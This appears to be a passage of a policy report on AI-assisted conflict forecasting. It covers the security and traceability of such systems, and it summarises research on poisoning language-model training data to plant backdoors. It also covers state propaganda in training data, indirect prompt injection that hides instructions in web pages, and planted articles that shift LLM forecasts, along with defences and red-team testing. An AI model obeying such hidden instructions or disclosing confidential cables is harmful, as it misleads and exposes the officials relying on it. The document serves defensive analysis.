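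The UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute ran the largest data-poisoning experiment at the time. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes on text that included documents teaching them to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. Hidden behaviour triggered in this way is called a "backdoor". Adding 250 documents created the backdoor in every model, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

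The number of documents needed may vary. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poisoning depends on its size and on how far its training has progressed. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar backdoor. Gibberish is also simple to teach, whereas an adversary of a forecasting system would want something subtler, such as a lower estimate whenever a question names a certain country. It is unknown how many documents that would take.

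The documents also have to get into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance for comments posted under web pages:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text extraction keeps them) × P(page passes the filters)

The three values were 3.4, 71.9 and 5.5 per cent, and their product is about 0.13 per cent. At that rate, an adversary who needed 250 documents would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which a state with automated accounts could do. Graf and colleagues then trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival. The models acquired the same preference, but the later training that turns a model into an assistant removed most of it, especially in larger models. About 40 per cent of the effect survived at 65 million parameters, and less than 15 per cent at 709 million.

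A government can poison a statistical system's training data without using a computer, by concealing killings. If it has concealed them for twenty years, the record from which VIEWS learns already contains false zeros.

### State propaganda in chatbots' answers

Governments influence language models by publishing large amounts of text. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a set of six studies by Waight, Yang and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026), found that 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents in one public training collection matched material coordinated by the Chinese state. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 per cent. When the researchers trained an open model further on as few as 6,400 such documents, nearly 80 per cent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's.

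The team also asked commercial chatbots the same questions about China in Chinese and in English. Human judges who did not know which answer was which rated the Chinese-language one more favourable in 75 per cent of comparisons. Across 37 countries, answers in the local language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. This last result is a correlation. The original audits date from 2023 and 2024.

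*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) divides state-backed media into outlets whose governments control the content and independent ones such as the BBC. In English web collections, the controlled outlets' share of state-backed pages rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. Much of the recent rise happened because independent publishers began blocking the programs that collect pages for AI training. State-backed media are still only about 0.2 per cent of all English pages, but they make up 17.8 per cent of pages in Uyghur and 7.8 per cent in Belarusian.

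Li and colleagues also asked four older models which country owned each of 251 disputed territories, and gave them articles from the claimants' state media. The models' answers agreed with Wikipedia less often in 8 of 16 combinations of model and source, and more often in only 2. Wikipedia is an imperfect standard for territorial disputes, and state media can report accurately, but a forecaster that draws on one side's media before a border war would start from that side's version of the dispute.

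In the most quoted audit, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025, cited in *TildeOpen LLM*, 2026) found that ten leading chatbots repeated false narratives from a Russian network in about a third of their responses. The auditors presumably asked about those narratives, so the rate for ordinary questions would be much lower. None of these audits included questions that called for a probability. They make it plausible that propaganda tilts forecasts, but don't show by how much.

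### Hidden instructions and theft

A web page can contain text that people don't notice but a language model reads, such as an instruction to ignore other sources. NIST lists this indirect prompt injection as a threat to integrity, availability and privacy, because the instruction might change the answer, stall the system or make it disclose confidential material. Disclosure is a particular concern when an agent can both open web pages and read embassy cables.

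Commercial products such as Microsoft's Prompt Shields screen incoming documents for such instructions. They would not necessarily stop a planted news report, because a false report contains no instructions. A safer design also limits what the agent can do if the screening fails. For example, one program could read the web without access to cables and pass only a summary to the program that has access. The summary could still be false, but a hidden instruction in a web page could not make the first program reveal cables it cannot access.

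Attackers can gain from stealing query logs or models even when the forecasts are public. They can learn what a ministry fears from a log showing that it asks every morning about a coup in an allied capital. With a stolen model, they can carry out white-box rather than black-box attacks, testing them on the copy first. Limiting who can query a system, and how often, makes the model harder to copy. Separate permissions for changing data, code and model weights reduce the damage one dishonest employee can do. Access controls don't prevent manipulation through open news sources, however, because anyone can publish there.

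### Independent sources

The traditional defence against a planted story is corroboration. Suppose the risk of violence is 4 per cent before any reports, and a report of rebels gathering is three times as likely if violence is coming as if it is not. One such report raises the risk to about 11 per cent. Three reports by journalists who each checked for themselves raise it to about 53 per cent. But if three outlets copied the same story, they count as one report, and the risk is still about 11 per cent.

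News outlets often copy one another. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media* estimated that when other Russian outlets used a quotation after state-controlled media had used it, an average of about 24 per cent of cases were due to state media's influence. The figure was similar for Radio Echo Moscow, an independent station. A forecasting system should therefore group reports by their original source before counting them, which requires records of where each report came from.

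Language models do not reliably take an article's source into account by themselves. Lu and Zhang attributed the same planted articles to major news agencies, obscure websites or the archive's most common outlets, and the forecasts moved by 21 or 22 percentage points each time. Restricting the system to the 2,000 most common publishers stopped articles from unknown sites without reducing accuracy. The restriction failed completely when the planted articles carried the name of an approved publisher, so software would have to verify the publisher with something a forger cannot copy, such as a digital signature.

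Analysts can learn from a planted story once they have identified it. UNSSC, the UN's staff college, notes in its account of a 2026 panel that manipulated information may reveal what an actor intends. If the neighbouring state invented the rebels in the hills, for example, the Africa desk should disregard the reports of rebels and treat the neighbour as a possible threat.

### How well defences work

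Zhang and Stadie tested two automatic defences on the share-price questions. In filtering, a model removes any passage it classifies as invented. In partitioning, the system splits the archive into eight parts, makes a separate forecast from each, and uses the median as its final forecast. A single false article can affect only one of the eight forecasts.

| Defence | Reversals with one false article | What got past it | Cost |
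|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 23%, down from 74% | A genuine article with one altered fact: 32% reversed, with or without the filter | Discarded 34% of genuine passages |
| Partitioning | 14%, down from 82% | Four rewritten versions of the story: 38% reversed | Changed 21% of decisions when there was no attack |
| Both | 11% | Sixteen altered copies: 18% reversed | Discarded 39% of genuine news; 48 model calls instead of one |

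About 9 per cent of forecasts in the combined test reversed by chance, so the two defences together almost eliminated the effect of a single article. Rerunning the undefended eight-forecast system also changed 9 per cent of decisions, so partitioning caused only about 12 of the 21 percentage points. Partitioning is available only to an organisation that controls its own archive, so a system that searches the open web has to rely on filtering.

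Filtering out false passages also removes genuine ones, because the model cannot check events that happened after its training. When the models judged passages one at a time, they flagged 98 per cent of the false ones as invented, but also 46 per cent of the genuine ones. This is a serious problem for early warning, because the first report of a massacre in a remote district looks much like an invented one, and removing it helps a government that wants to hide the killings.

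Stricter article selection can also make a forecasting system easier to manipulate. Lu and Zhang's more cautious forecaster kept only the most relevant articles, and five planted articles changed its forecasts more than they changed the less selective version's. The planted articles were written for the question, so they passed the relevance test more easily than real news did.

A ministry can test its own system with a red-team exercise, in which trusted staff play the adversary. They would need a sealed copy of the archive, so that no invented story reaches the public, and a fixed limit on the number of articles they can insert, such as one or ten. The main result should be how far they can move a probability towards a level that would trigger action, because counting forecasts that cross 50 per cent is of little use for rare events. Analysts should take part without knowing which forecasts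 are affected, because a 15-point shift does less harm if one of them asks within the hour why only one news agency has the story. For a statistical system, the team could insert invented events into a copy of the latest UCDP data and find the smallest number of deaths that raises the alarm.

Official guidance offers no complete solution. NIST's taxonomy is voluntary and describes many current defences as empirical and limited. NIST (2026) also lists guidance on secure software development for generative AI and a centre that helps test commercial systems. When the taxonomy came out, Nextgov/FCW's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) quoted an assessment that "the number and power of attacks are greater than the available mitigation techniques", which the experiments of 2026 support.

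### When the supplier is the risk

A ministry that builds its forecaster around a commercial language model depends on the company that runs the model, which can change it, restrict its uses or withdraw it. The company may also answer to another government. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes rules that require Chinese developers to restrict politically sensitive content. Such rules could affect what a model reports about Taiwan, for example.

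In the leading legal dispute over supplier dependence, the Pentagon has designated Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, as a supply-chain risk. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, as The Next Web recounts in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The designation covers the company's models whatever their purpose, so a contractor that uses Claude to forecast wars for the Pentagon would presumably have to replace it.

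The government's central argument for labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk is that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations, according to Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a commentary on a conservative website. On 25 September 2026 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the panel found "ample support" for it. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

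On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, it argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that the secretary did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The company also warns that American firms could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

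A federal court in California had already ruled for Anthropic in August on a parallel designation under a different law, finding it unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full appeals court would probably rehear the other case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. By early December the full court had apparently not decided whether to rehear the case, so the panel's ruling stood.

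As the government rightly says, a supplier that controls a model has power over everyone who depends on it. This applies to every company that runs its own models, including those that accept the Pentagon's terms, so it does not by itself explain why Anthropic is a greater risk than its competitors. A limit that a company states openly in negotiations also differs from the supply-chain attacks in NIST's taxonomy, which involve malicious changes to a model. A buyer can plan around a stated limit. The dispute also shows that a forecasting team can lose its model because of a decision by either its supplier or its own government.

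The usual protection is to avoid depending on one model. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend that analysts compare the outputs of a suite of government and industry models, and they note that building systems in-house costs more but preserves control. A backup model needs its own record of scored forecasts before anyone relies on it, so the team should run it alongside the main model from the start. Using several suppliers does little to protect against false news, however. Zhang and Stadie tested five models, each from a different company, and all five usually followed the planted article.

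## Traceability: following a forecast back to its sources

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the American military planned to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report circulated that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report was wrong, as CNN revealed on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air before officials checked where the report had come from. They found that a special operations analyst had produced it using AI, and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

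Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the analyst queried the chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and reached a conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, which apparently made them look like those in any other report.

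The account rests on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying. The intelligence report assessed a present situation and was not a forecast, but a forecast can fail in the same way if a chatbot's guess about troop movements enters a briefing as fact and someone bases a warning on it.

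A record of sources could have helped officers catch the error earlier. If it had shown that a chatbot identified the cargo, an officer could have asked for the original intelligence before any aircraft took off. But the record alone could not have corrected the mistake. If the chatbot had misread a genuine document, a citation to that document would have looked sound until someone read it. If the document itself was wrong, reading it would not have helped.

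### Data, model and people

Someone investigating the Africa desk's 20 per cent warning would have to establish which data went in, which model and settings produced the figure, and who reviewed and used it. Official definitions of "traceable" tend to cover only part of this. The information is usually split between organisations. The VIEWS team can document its data and model, but only the foreign ministry knows who read the forecast and what they did next.

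A forecast can be fully traceable even if the model that produced it is not interpretable. Suppose a ministry runs a large neural network and keeps every input, every setting and the trained network itself. A year later, its staff can run the network again and reproduce its forecast of 20 per cent exactly, but they still can't explain why it was 20 and not 5.

The opposite case is a readable model with poor records. In the logistic regression, a coup attempt and fighting next door together raised the risk from 4 to 20 per cent. Suppose a disputed election alone would raise it by the same amount. Anyone can read the model, but without last March's inputs, nobody can tell which of these explains the forecast. Even ShapeFinder, which shows the past episodes behind each forecast, may pick different episodes after UCDP revises its records.

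### What a forecasting team has to keep

Tracing a forecast back to its sources requires a copy of the data as they stood on the day of the forecast. Citing "ACLED" as the source is not enough, because the data change afterwards, as they did when ACLED filled its gap for Nigeria. The team should store its copy with the release number and a fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents. The fingerprint will no longer match the file if anyone later changes even one death toll.

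Before raw data reach the model, a program adds up deaths by month, assigns them to grid squares and fills in missing values, perhaps with last year's figure or a regional average. Someone who sees an infant mortality rate in the model's inputs should be able to tell whether a statistics office measured it or a program filled it in. ODNI's AI directive addresses a version of this problem by calling for minimum standards for documenting "imputed, augmented, or synthetic" data used in training.

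Version-control software gives each change to a team's code a date, an author and an identifier, so a forecast can be labelled with the identifier of the exact code that produced it. To reproduce the forecast, the team also needs the trained model, the settings and the versions of any outside software. The versions matter because an update to a statistical package can change a result slightly even when the team's own code stays the same.

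Many models use random numbers, for example to choose which cases each tree in a random forest learns from. A program generates these numbers from a starting value called the seed, and the same seed produces the same sequence. Without a record of the seed, an investigator who reruns the model might get 18 or 23 per cent instead of the original figure, and couldn't tell whether the difference came from chance or from a mistake in the records.

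The team should then store the forecast as it went out and never overwrite it. If an analyst lowers the figure from 20 to 15 per cent because the border reports look doubtful, the record should include both numbers, the analyst's name, the time and the reason. This matters for systems such as Germany's PREVIEW, where regional desks add their own assessments to the output of statistical models (Zakotianskyi, 2025, *Beyond Closed Doors*). Without that record, nobody can tell later whether the model's forecasts or the desk's were more accurate.

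Finally, documentation helps people who were not involved in building the model. A model card briefly describes what a model is for, which data it was trained on, how well it did in tests and where it should not be used. The VIEWS website serves much the same purpose with its directory of models and catalogue of the input data for fatalities003. Because a card describes a model in general, it can't show what happened when a particular month's forecast was made.

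### VIEWS and its old database

VIEWS does most of this in public. In its report to a funder for 2025, PRIO gives the project five out of five for transparency and says that its production code is publicly available. The code has separate sections for the core pipeline, the individual models and the evaluation of forecasts. The rewritten pipeline now produces all the published forecasts, so outsiders can inspect the program behind this month's figures, which they cannot do with any of the intelligence agencies' systems.

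Older forecasts may be harder to reconstruct because of the database from 2020–21, which was hard to maintain and could not support grid-square forecasts for the whole world without extensive rewriting. If the team retires that database, anyone who wants to rerun a forecast from 2022 will depend on copies exported in a readable form. PRIO does not say whether such copies exist.

Money and organisation were part of the trouble. PRIO reports that a robust infrastructure took more resources than expected, which delayed the project and may make its final models less ambitious. The work was also split informally between Oslo and Uppsala, and PRIO plans to become the main host. Such record-keeping rarely leads to a publication or a better score, so a research team on short grants has little reason to prioritise it. A ministry that relies on the forecasts could pay for it directly.

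### Trying to rebuild a published system

The value of records depends on how well outsiders can use them. For a master's thesis in computer science, Zakotianskyi tried to match ConflictForecast using only open data and tools. ConflictForecast had released its data and code in the past, but according to the thesis, it had shared no new reproducible code since 2022, and its public dataset began only in 2010 and held about 40 per cent of its models' training data.

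On that public dataset, the best open model scored 0.695 for predicting conflict onsets from 2018 to 2023, on a measure that combines precision and recall across all thresholds. ConflictForecast's best model scored 0.729. Zakotianskyi suspected that the missing years explained the gap and rebuilt the longer history from UCDP's records, following ConflictForecast's published approach as closely as possible. With data back to 1989 and the news topics that ConflictForecast does publish, the best open model scored 0.732.

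ConflictForecast still scored higher, at 0.236 against 0.218, for countries that had been at peace for at least five years, the cases that matter most for early warning. It draws its topics from Factiva, a commercial news archive. The public dataset lacks news from before 2010, which might account for the remaining gap, although the thesis does not test this.

Zakotianskyi describes the result as a successful reproduction of ConflictForecast's performance, which is fair for the average score. But two systems can both score 0.73 and give quite different warnings for the same country. An official who wants to know where a particular forecast of 20 per cent came from can't find out from a different system that scores equally well. Tracing the forecast would require rerunning ConflictForecast's own code on its own data, then comparing the forecasts country by country.

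The thesis also shows how easily a forecast can become hard to trace. It includes forecasts for May 2025 to April 2026. The main text dates the latest input data to May 2024, but the map's caption gives May 2025. One of these dates is presumably a mistake. An extra year of data could matter a great deal for a country where a war had just begun or ended, and a reader could find out which date is right only by checking the code and data, which Zakotianskyi published.

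Zakotianskyi and PRIO disagree about how open VIEWS is. In the thesis, Zakotianskyi writes that some of the project's models are not open-source and that not all of its data are public. PRIO, reporting six months later, says that the project shares all its code, data and methods with anyone interested. Both could have been right at the time, since the team was replacing its pipeline during 2025. Someone outside the project could check by trying to reproduce its forecasts for a past month exactly.

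Outsiders cannot trace the forecasts of some systems back to their sources. Zakotianskyi lists PREVIEW and ICEWS as closed-source. ICEWS is a crisis-warning system that the American defence research agency DARPA originally developed and a contractor now maintains. Commercial language-model forecasters are not much easier to trace, so Zhang and Stadie had to test rebuilt versions of two of them.

### When the forecaster is a language model

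A team can keep a random forest it trained itself indefinitely, but the supplier of a rented language model keeps the model on its own computers and may update it under the same name or withdraw it. A ministry that asks in December 2027 why its system gave a probability of 20 per cent in December 2026 may no longer have access to the model that produced the forecast.

ODNI's directive requires an agency to give at least 30 days' notice of an expected change to its AI that could significantly harm another agency's operations. The rule applies only between agencies, so a commercial supplier would have a similar duty only if its contract included one. It is safer for the ministry to use a model that it can download and store, though it may have to accept a weaker one.

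Even an unchanged model may not repeat its answer. A language model usually picks each piece of text partly at random, and an agent that opens a different article first may follow a different line of enquiry. The effect varies between studies. The models in Andrews and Sarkar's test nearly always repeated their answers, while the averaged forecasts in Zhang and Stadie's sometimes led to a different decision. The system should therefore store the result of every run, including those it discarded. If eight runs gave figures between 3 and 45 per cent, the official should know that the 20 per cent forecast was their average.

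A rerun may be impossible or inconclusive, so tracing a forecast depends more on the stored record. The record needs to include the exact model version, the question, any standing instructions, the searches the model made and a copy of each page it opened. A link is not enough because the page may change or disappear. A news page that now reports thirty deaths may have mentioned only gunfire on the morning of the forecast. FINOS's *Providing Citations and Source Traceability for AI-Generated Information*, guidance from a finance-industry software foundation, recommends storing copies of key public pages and citing the specific version the AI used.

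A cited page may also fail to support the claim beside it. To measure this, a checker can go through a forecast sentence by sentence and calculate two rates:

Citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

Citation recall = claims with a supporting citation / all claims that need one

Suppose a forecast makes ten factual claims and gives one citation for each of eight of them, and six of those citations support their claims. Citation precision is 75 per cent (six of eight citations) and recall is 60 per cent (six of ten claims). The checker needs saved copies of the cited pages, because a page can change and make a claim that was accurate in March look invented by June. The checker should also note which claims failed, because a wrong date for a minor speech matters less than a wrong claim that soldiers have left their posts.

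ForecastBench and Metaculus score only the probability, so they do not penalize a forecaster for a citation that does not support its claim. In the German study of soldiers, the search tool answered a trick question by citing a passage that seemed to fit, which gives some idea of the risk.

High scores on both rates would show that the cited pages support the text, but not that those pages produced the forecast. The deletion tests on Eternis-Forecaster found unmentioned influences, so the log should list everything the model read as well as what it cited.

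### Endnotes in secret reports

American intelligence analysts follow detailed rules on citing sources, set out in ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. The current version dates from 2015. It requires a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or a judgement depends on one. Each endnote gives the originator, a title, a date, the classification and an identifier that lets a reader find the document. Analysts should also describe the source's quality, including its age, its possible bias and any chance of deception. For a whole report, the directive strongly encourages a summary of which sources matter most and where they conflict.

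One of its rules, which applies directly to the Chinese ship, is that an endnote should refer to the most original source that presents the information in usable form. An analyst who had learned about the cargo from a chatbot would have had to look for the document the answer was based on, and might have found that the two differed.

The rule may not have applied. ICD 206 covers only the types of product on a list agreed by intelligence agencies, which may not have included a special operations analyst's report. The directive also lets an agency send out a report without full sourcing in a crisis or a time-sensitive military operation, then reissue it with the sources within 30 days. This exception is reasonable because full sourcing could delay a warning of an imminent attack, but it covers the situations in which a mistake can do the most harm in the least time. Adding a one-line note that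 AI identified the cargo would take only seconds.

ODNI's AI directive requires that recipients be told, for instance through a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless operational or security considerations prevent it. Practice in the armed forces appears to be looser. Schuler, citing CNN, reports that military and intelligence organisations use different systems and safety procedures and have no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

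A supplementary standard, ICS 206-01, has covered open sources and AI since December 2024. Federal News Network reported that it replaced a non-public 2017 version and covers both generative AI and classification models. According to Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT*, an account for open-source intelligence practitioners, the standard treats an AI tool as a source in its own right. A reader should learn enough about the tool to judge how far to trust its contribution.

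The standard also covers data that several organisations have handled. If the provider did not create the data, the citation should identify who did, where the data are held and what the provider changed. Citing only "VIEWS" would not be enough, because VIEWS forecasts are based on other organisations' data. The analyst doesn't need to list thousands of events, since ICD 206 instructs analysts to avoid exhaustive lists. Naming the model, the month of the forecast and the data releases used would be enough to start tracing the forecast.

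Classification limits who can trace a forecast back to its sources. When an agency prepares a report for readers with a lower clearance, it has to modify the source details or, if necessary, remove them, and it always removes them from anything it publishes. Sometimes only an unclassified identifier remains, so the Africa desk might see that a judgement rests on a numbered report but be unable to open it.

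AI can make a forecast harder to check by raising its classification. Under ODNI's directive, if a system could reveal secret data it has processed, its output normally takes the highest classification among those data. Staff can apply a lower marking where official guidance allows it. Without that step, a chatbot that has processed one intercepted message and two hundred newspaper articles may produce a warning that few people are cleared to read, even if everything in it came from the newspapers. Using separate systems for open and secret sources would let more people check the part based on open sources.

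An inspector can still trace a judgement to its sources when most readers cannot. ICD 206 requires agencies to keep the fully sourced version of a report as a document of record, so an inspector with the right clearance can check it and tell a parliamentary committee whether the sources support the judgement, without naming the sources. The committee would have to trust the inspector, but that is less to ask than trusting the agency that wrote the report.

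### Reconstructing one warning a year later

A ministry can find out whether its records are good enough by picking an old warning and trying to reconstruct it. Suppose the parliamentary committee asks about the Africa desk's warning twelve months after it went out. The investigator would need these records:

| Record | What the investigator can establish |
|---|---|
| The forecast as issued, with its date and time | What the official actually saw |
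| Copies of the input data, with release numbers and fingerprints | What anyone could have known that day |
| The features after processing, with filled-in values marked | Whether a guess or a measurement raised the risk |
| Code, trained model, settings, software versions and seeds | Whether a rerun gives 20 per cent |
| All of the above for the previous month | Why the figure rose from 4 per cent |
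| For a language model: version, instructions, searches, saved pages and every run | What the model read, and whether 20 per cent was a typical answer |
| The model card and past scores as they stood then | What users knew about the system's weaknesses |
| Edits and reviews, with names, times and reasons | Whether a person changed the figure |
| The list of recipients and a note of the decision | Who acted on the warning, or chose not to |

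The previous month's records are easy to overlook. With them, the investigator can run each month's data through each month's model. The results might look like this:

| | Last month's data | This month's data |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4% | 7% |
| New model | 15% | 20% |

Most of the rise came from the new model. Events in the country added only three to five percentage points, depending on which model is used to measure their effect. An official could have misread the jump from 4 to 20 per cent as a sign that the country had suddenly become more dangerous. VIEWS changed models in November 2025, so its users could have faced this problem. Publishing both models' forecasts for the month of a changeover would largely solve it.

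Some public bodies already have to keep part of this material. The US Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025) tells the owners of AI systems to capture prompts and AI-generated content as potential records, along with any later revisions and feedback. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* says that AI-generated content a government agency creates or receives is an official record, and that the agency must keep it as long as it would keep a similar document written by a person.

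Retention periods can be too short. ODNI's sourcing directive requires agencies to keep a record of changeable sources, such as web pages, for at least one year. If a committee asks for the record after thirteen months, it may no longer exist. For a report whose judgements cover a stated period, the agency keeps the source information for that period or five years, whichever is shorter. A three-year forecast could therefore lose its sources just as the three years end and evaluators can score all of it. It would be more useful to keep the sources for a year or two after UCDP publishes its final data for the last month of the forecast.

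The ministry should try the exercise before anyone demands it, with a time limit of perhaps two days. A statistical system passes if the rerun matches the published figure. A fairer test for a language model is whether the investigator can retrieve the original answer and every page the model used to produce it. The investigator should be someone who joined after the warning went out, because the people who built the system can fill gaps in the records from memory.

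## What the requirements cost in accuracy and where they conflict

A ministry choosing between two forecasting systems may find that nobody can interpret the more accurate one. The argument for buying it anyway has three premises: complex models forecast conflict better than interpretable ones, the extra accuracy is large enough to change decisions, and testing can show that a model works even if nobody understands how. If all three are true, a ministry that insists on an interpretable model accepts avoidable mistakes so that it can explain its forecasts.

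Medicine offers a precedent for relying on tests. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

The best-known reply comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models people can read directly. Rudin wrote that simple models often do as well as complex ones when the inputs are a table of meaningful features. A post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because it would then be identical to the model, making the original unnecessary. People also find it harder to spot a wrong input in a complicated model. Rudin proposed that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well.

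*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) treats interpretability as a limit on which models a builder may choose. The best interpretable model can't be more accurate than the best model overall, but it may well be as accurate, so nobody should assume in advance that requiring interpretability will reduce accuracy. When there are few wars to learn from, choosing from the full set of models can even produce worse forecasts, because the full set contains more models that fit the past by accident.

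United Nations University's *Preventing War Requires Smarter Tools and Stronger Governance* (2026) argues that because a warning can stigmatise a country or help justify an intervention, accuracy alone is not a sufficient reason to adopt a system, and officials must be able to challenge its warnings. Someone who accepts this would want a readable or at least auditable model even if it were somewhat less accurate, but for others it matters how much accuracy is lost.

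### Errors that favoured complex models

The usual view in the field is that meeting these requirements reduces accuracy. *Using machine learning to forecast conflict events for use in forced migration models*, for instance, describes logistic regression as interpretable but says that it often misses non-linear relationships and that researchers have turned to machine learning for its greater accuracy.

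Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, checked the evidence for this. From 124 papers they selected the 12 that predicted civil war, tested their models on separate data, and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 contained serious errors, and these four were the only ones that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. In each case information had leaked from the test data into the training data, which can happen, for example, when researchers fill in missing values using the whole dataset before setting the test years aside. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models had no advantage in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead fell from 0.14 to 0.01 on the AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen outbreak a higher risk than a randomly chosen peaceful case.

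The same study helps to settle a dispute about whether theory improves forecasts. Blair and Sambanis (2020), in *Forecasting Civil Wars*, reported that a short model based on theories of conflict escalation predicted the onset of civil war better than models assembled without a theory. Its AUC was 0.82 for forecasts one month ahead and 0.85 for six months. Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021), in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict*, found several mistakes in the procedure, including two incorrectly set up rival models. After correcting the mistakes, they found that several rivals outperformed the theory-based model. Blair and Sambanis (2021), in *Is Theory Useful for Conflict Prediction?*, called that claim false and said it depended on a minor technical question about whether to smooth the curve used to calculate the AUC.

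Smoothing could matter this much because the test data contained only 11 onsets. The unsmoothed curve has one step per onset, and smoothing replaces the steps with an assumed shape. If a model moved a single onset from the top of its risk ranking to the bottom, its AUC would fall by one eleventh, or 0.09. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 around the 0.85, and found that the theory-based model was not significantly better than the alternatives. The test data contained too few wars to settle the dispute in either side's favour. The dispute was also about which inputs to use, so it bears only indirectly on readability. A model can use a short list of theoretically sensible inputs and still be impossible to read.

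### Past deaths and little else

Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025), in *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*, tested how much accuracy long lists of inputs add. They forecast monthly deaths from 2018 to 2024 in about 50 countries with three random forests. The first used only past deaths, as totals for each of the last six months and for the previous year. The second added national conditions such as income, population, type of government and ethnic diversity. The third used those conditions without the monthly totals.

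Adding the national conditions cut the average error, on a logarithmic scale, from 0.572 to 0.571, each with a margin of error of 0.019. This 0.2 per cent improvement was not statistically significant. The model without the monthly totals did 30 per cent worse, although it still included the previous year's deaths, so most of the useful information evidently lay in the latest months. Forecasts three and six months ahead gave similar results. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016), an older study of wars between states, found that adding outside variables to a model of past conflict usually made its predictions worse.

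Chadefaux and Schincariol attribute this to how violence develops. An attack provokes retaliation, armies need time to resupply, and fighting comes in bursts. These patterns show up in recent death counts but not in yearly income figures. They conclude that forecasters should prefer simple models of past violence, and they describe these models as transparent.

That description is too generous, because all three models were random forests. A ministry would have the advantage of checking only seven inputs, but it still couldn't follow how the trees combined them. The obvious next step is to give the same seven inputs to a regression that fits on a page. The study also included only countries with at least 50 months of recorded deaths. Chadefaux and Schincariol acknowledge that past deaths provide no signal in countries that have had none, so their result does not apply to the Africa desk's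 country.

### Two deep-learning systems

Some recent systems give up readability altogether. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (von der Maase, 2025) describes HydraNet, a neural network from PRIO that predicts future monthly maps of deaths from past ones, using only data on three kinds of past violence. For state-based conflict in Africa, it scored 0.304 on average precision, a measure that combines precision and recall across thresholds, against 0.272 for the 2020 version of VIEWS. Von der Maase trained the network 12 times, reported the run closest to the average, and called the variation between runs negligible without giving a figure. If that is right, HydraNet's lead of 0.032 is larger than the variation.

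HydraNet ranks squares much better than it estimates probabilities. Its Brier score was 0.009 (lower is better), against 0.005 for VIEWS and 0.007 for a rule that predicts no change. Violence occurs in only about 0.5 per cent of squares in a given month, so assigning every square that probability would also score about 0.005. An official could use HydraNet to list the most dangerous squares, but its percentages are not accurate enough to take literally.

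*Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, a December 2025 paper by Iacus, Qi and colleagues, claims that its system offers both accuracy and insight. They compared the system's forecasts of deaths from August 2024 to July 2025 with those of VIEWS and four other models. For countries, the typical error (root mean square) one month ahead was 105 deaths for DynAttn and 282 for VIEWS. Twelve months ahead, it was 278 for DynAttn and 505 for VIEWS.

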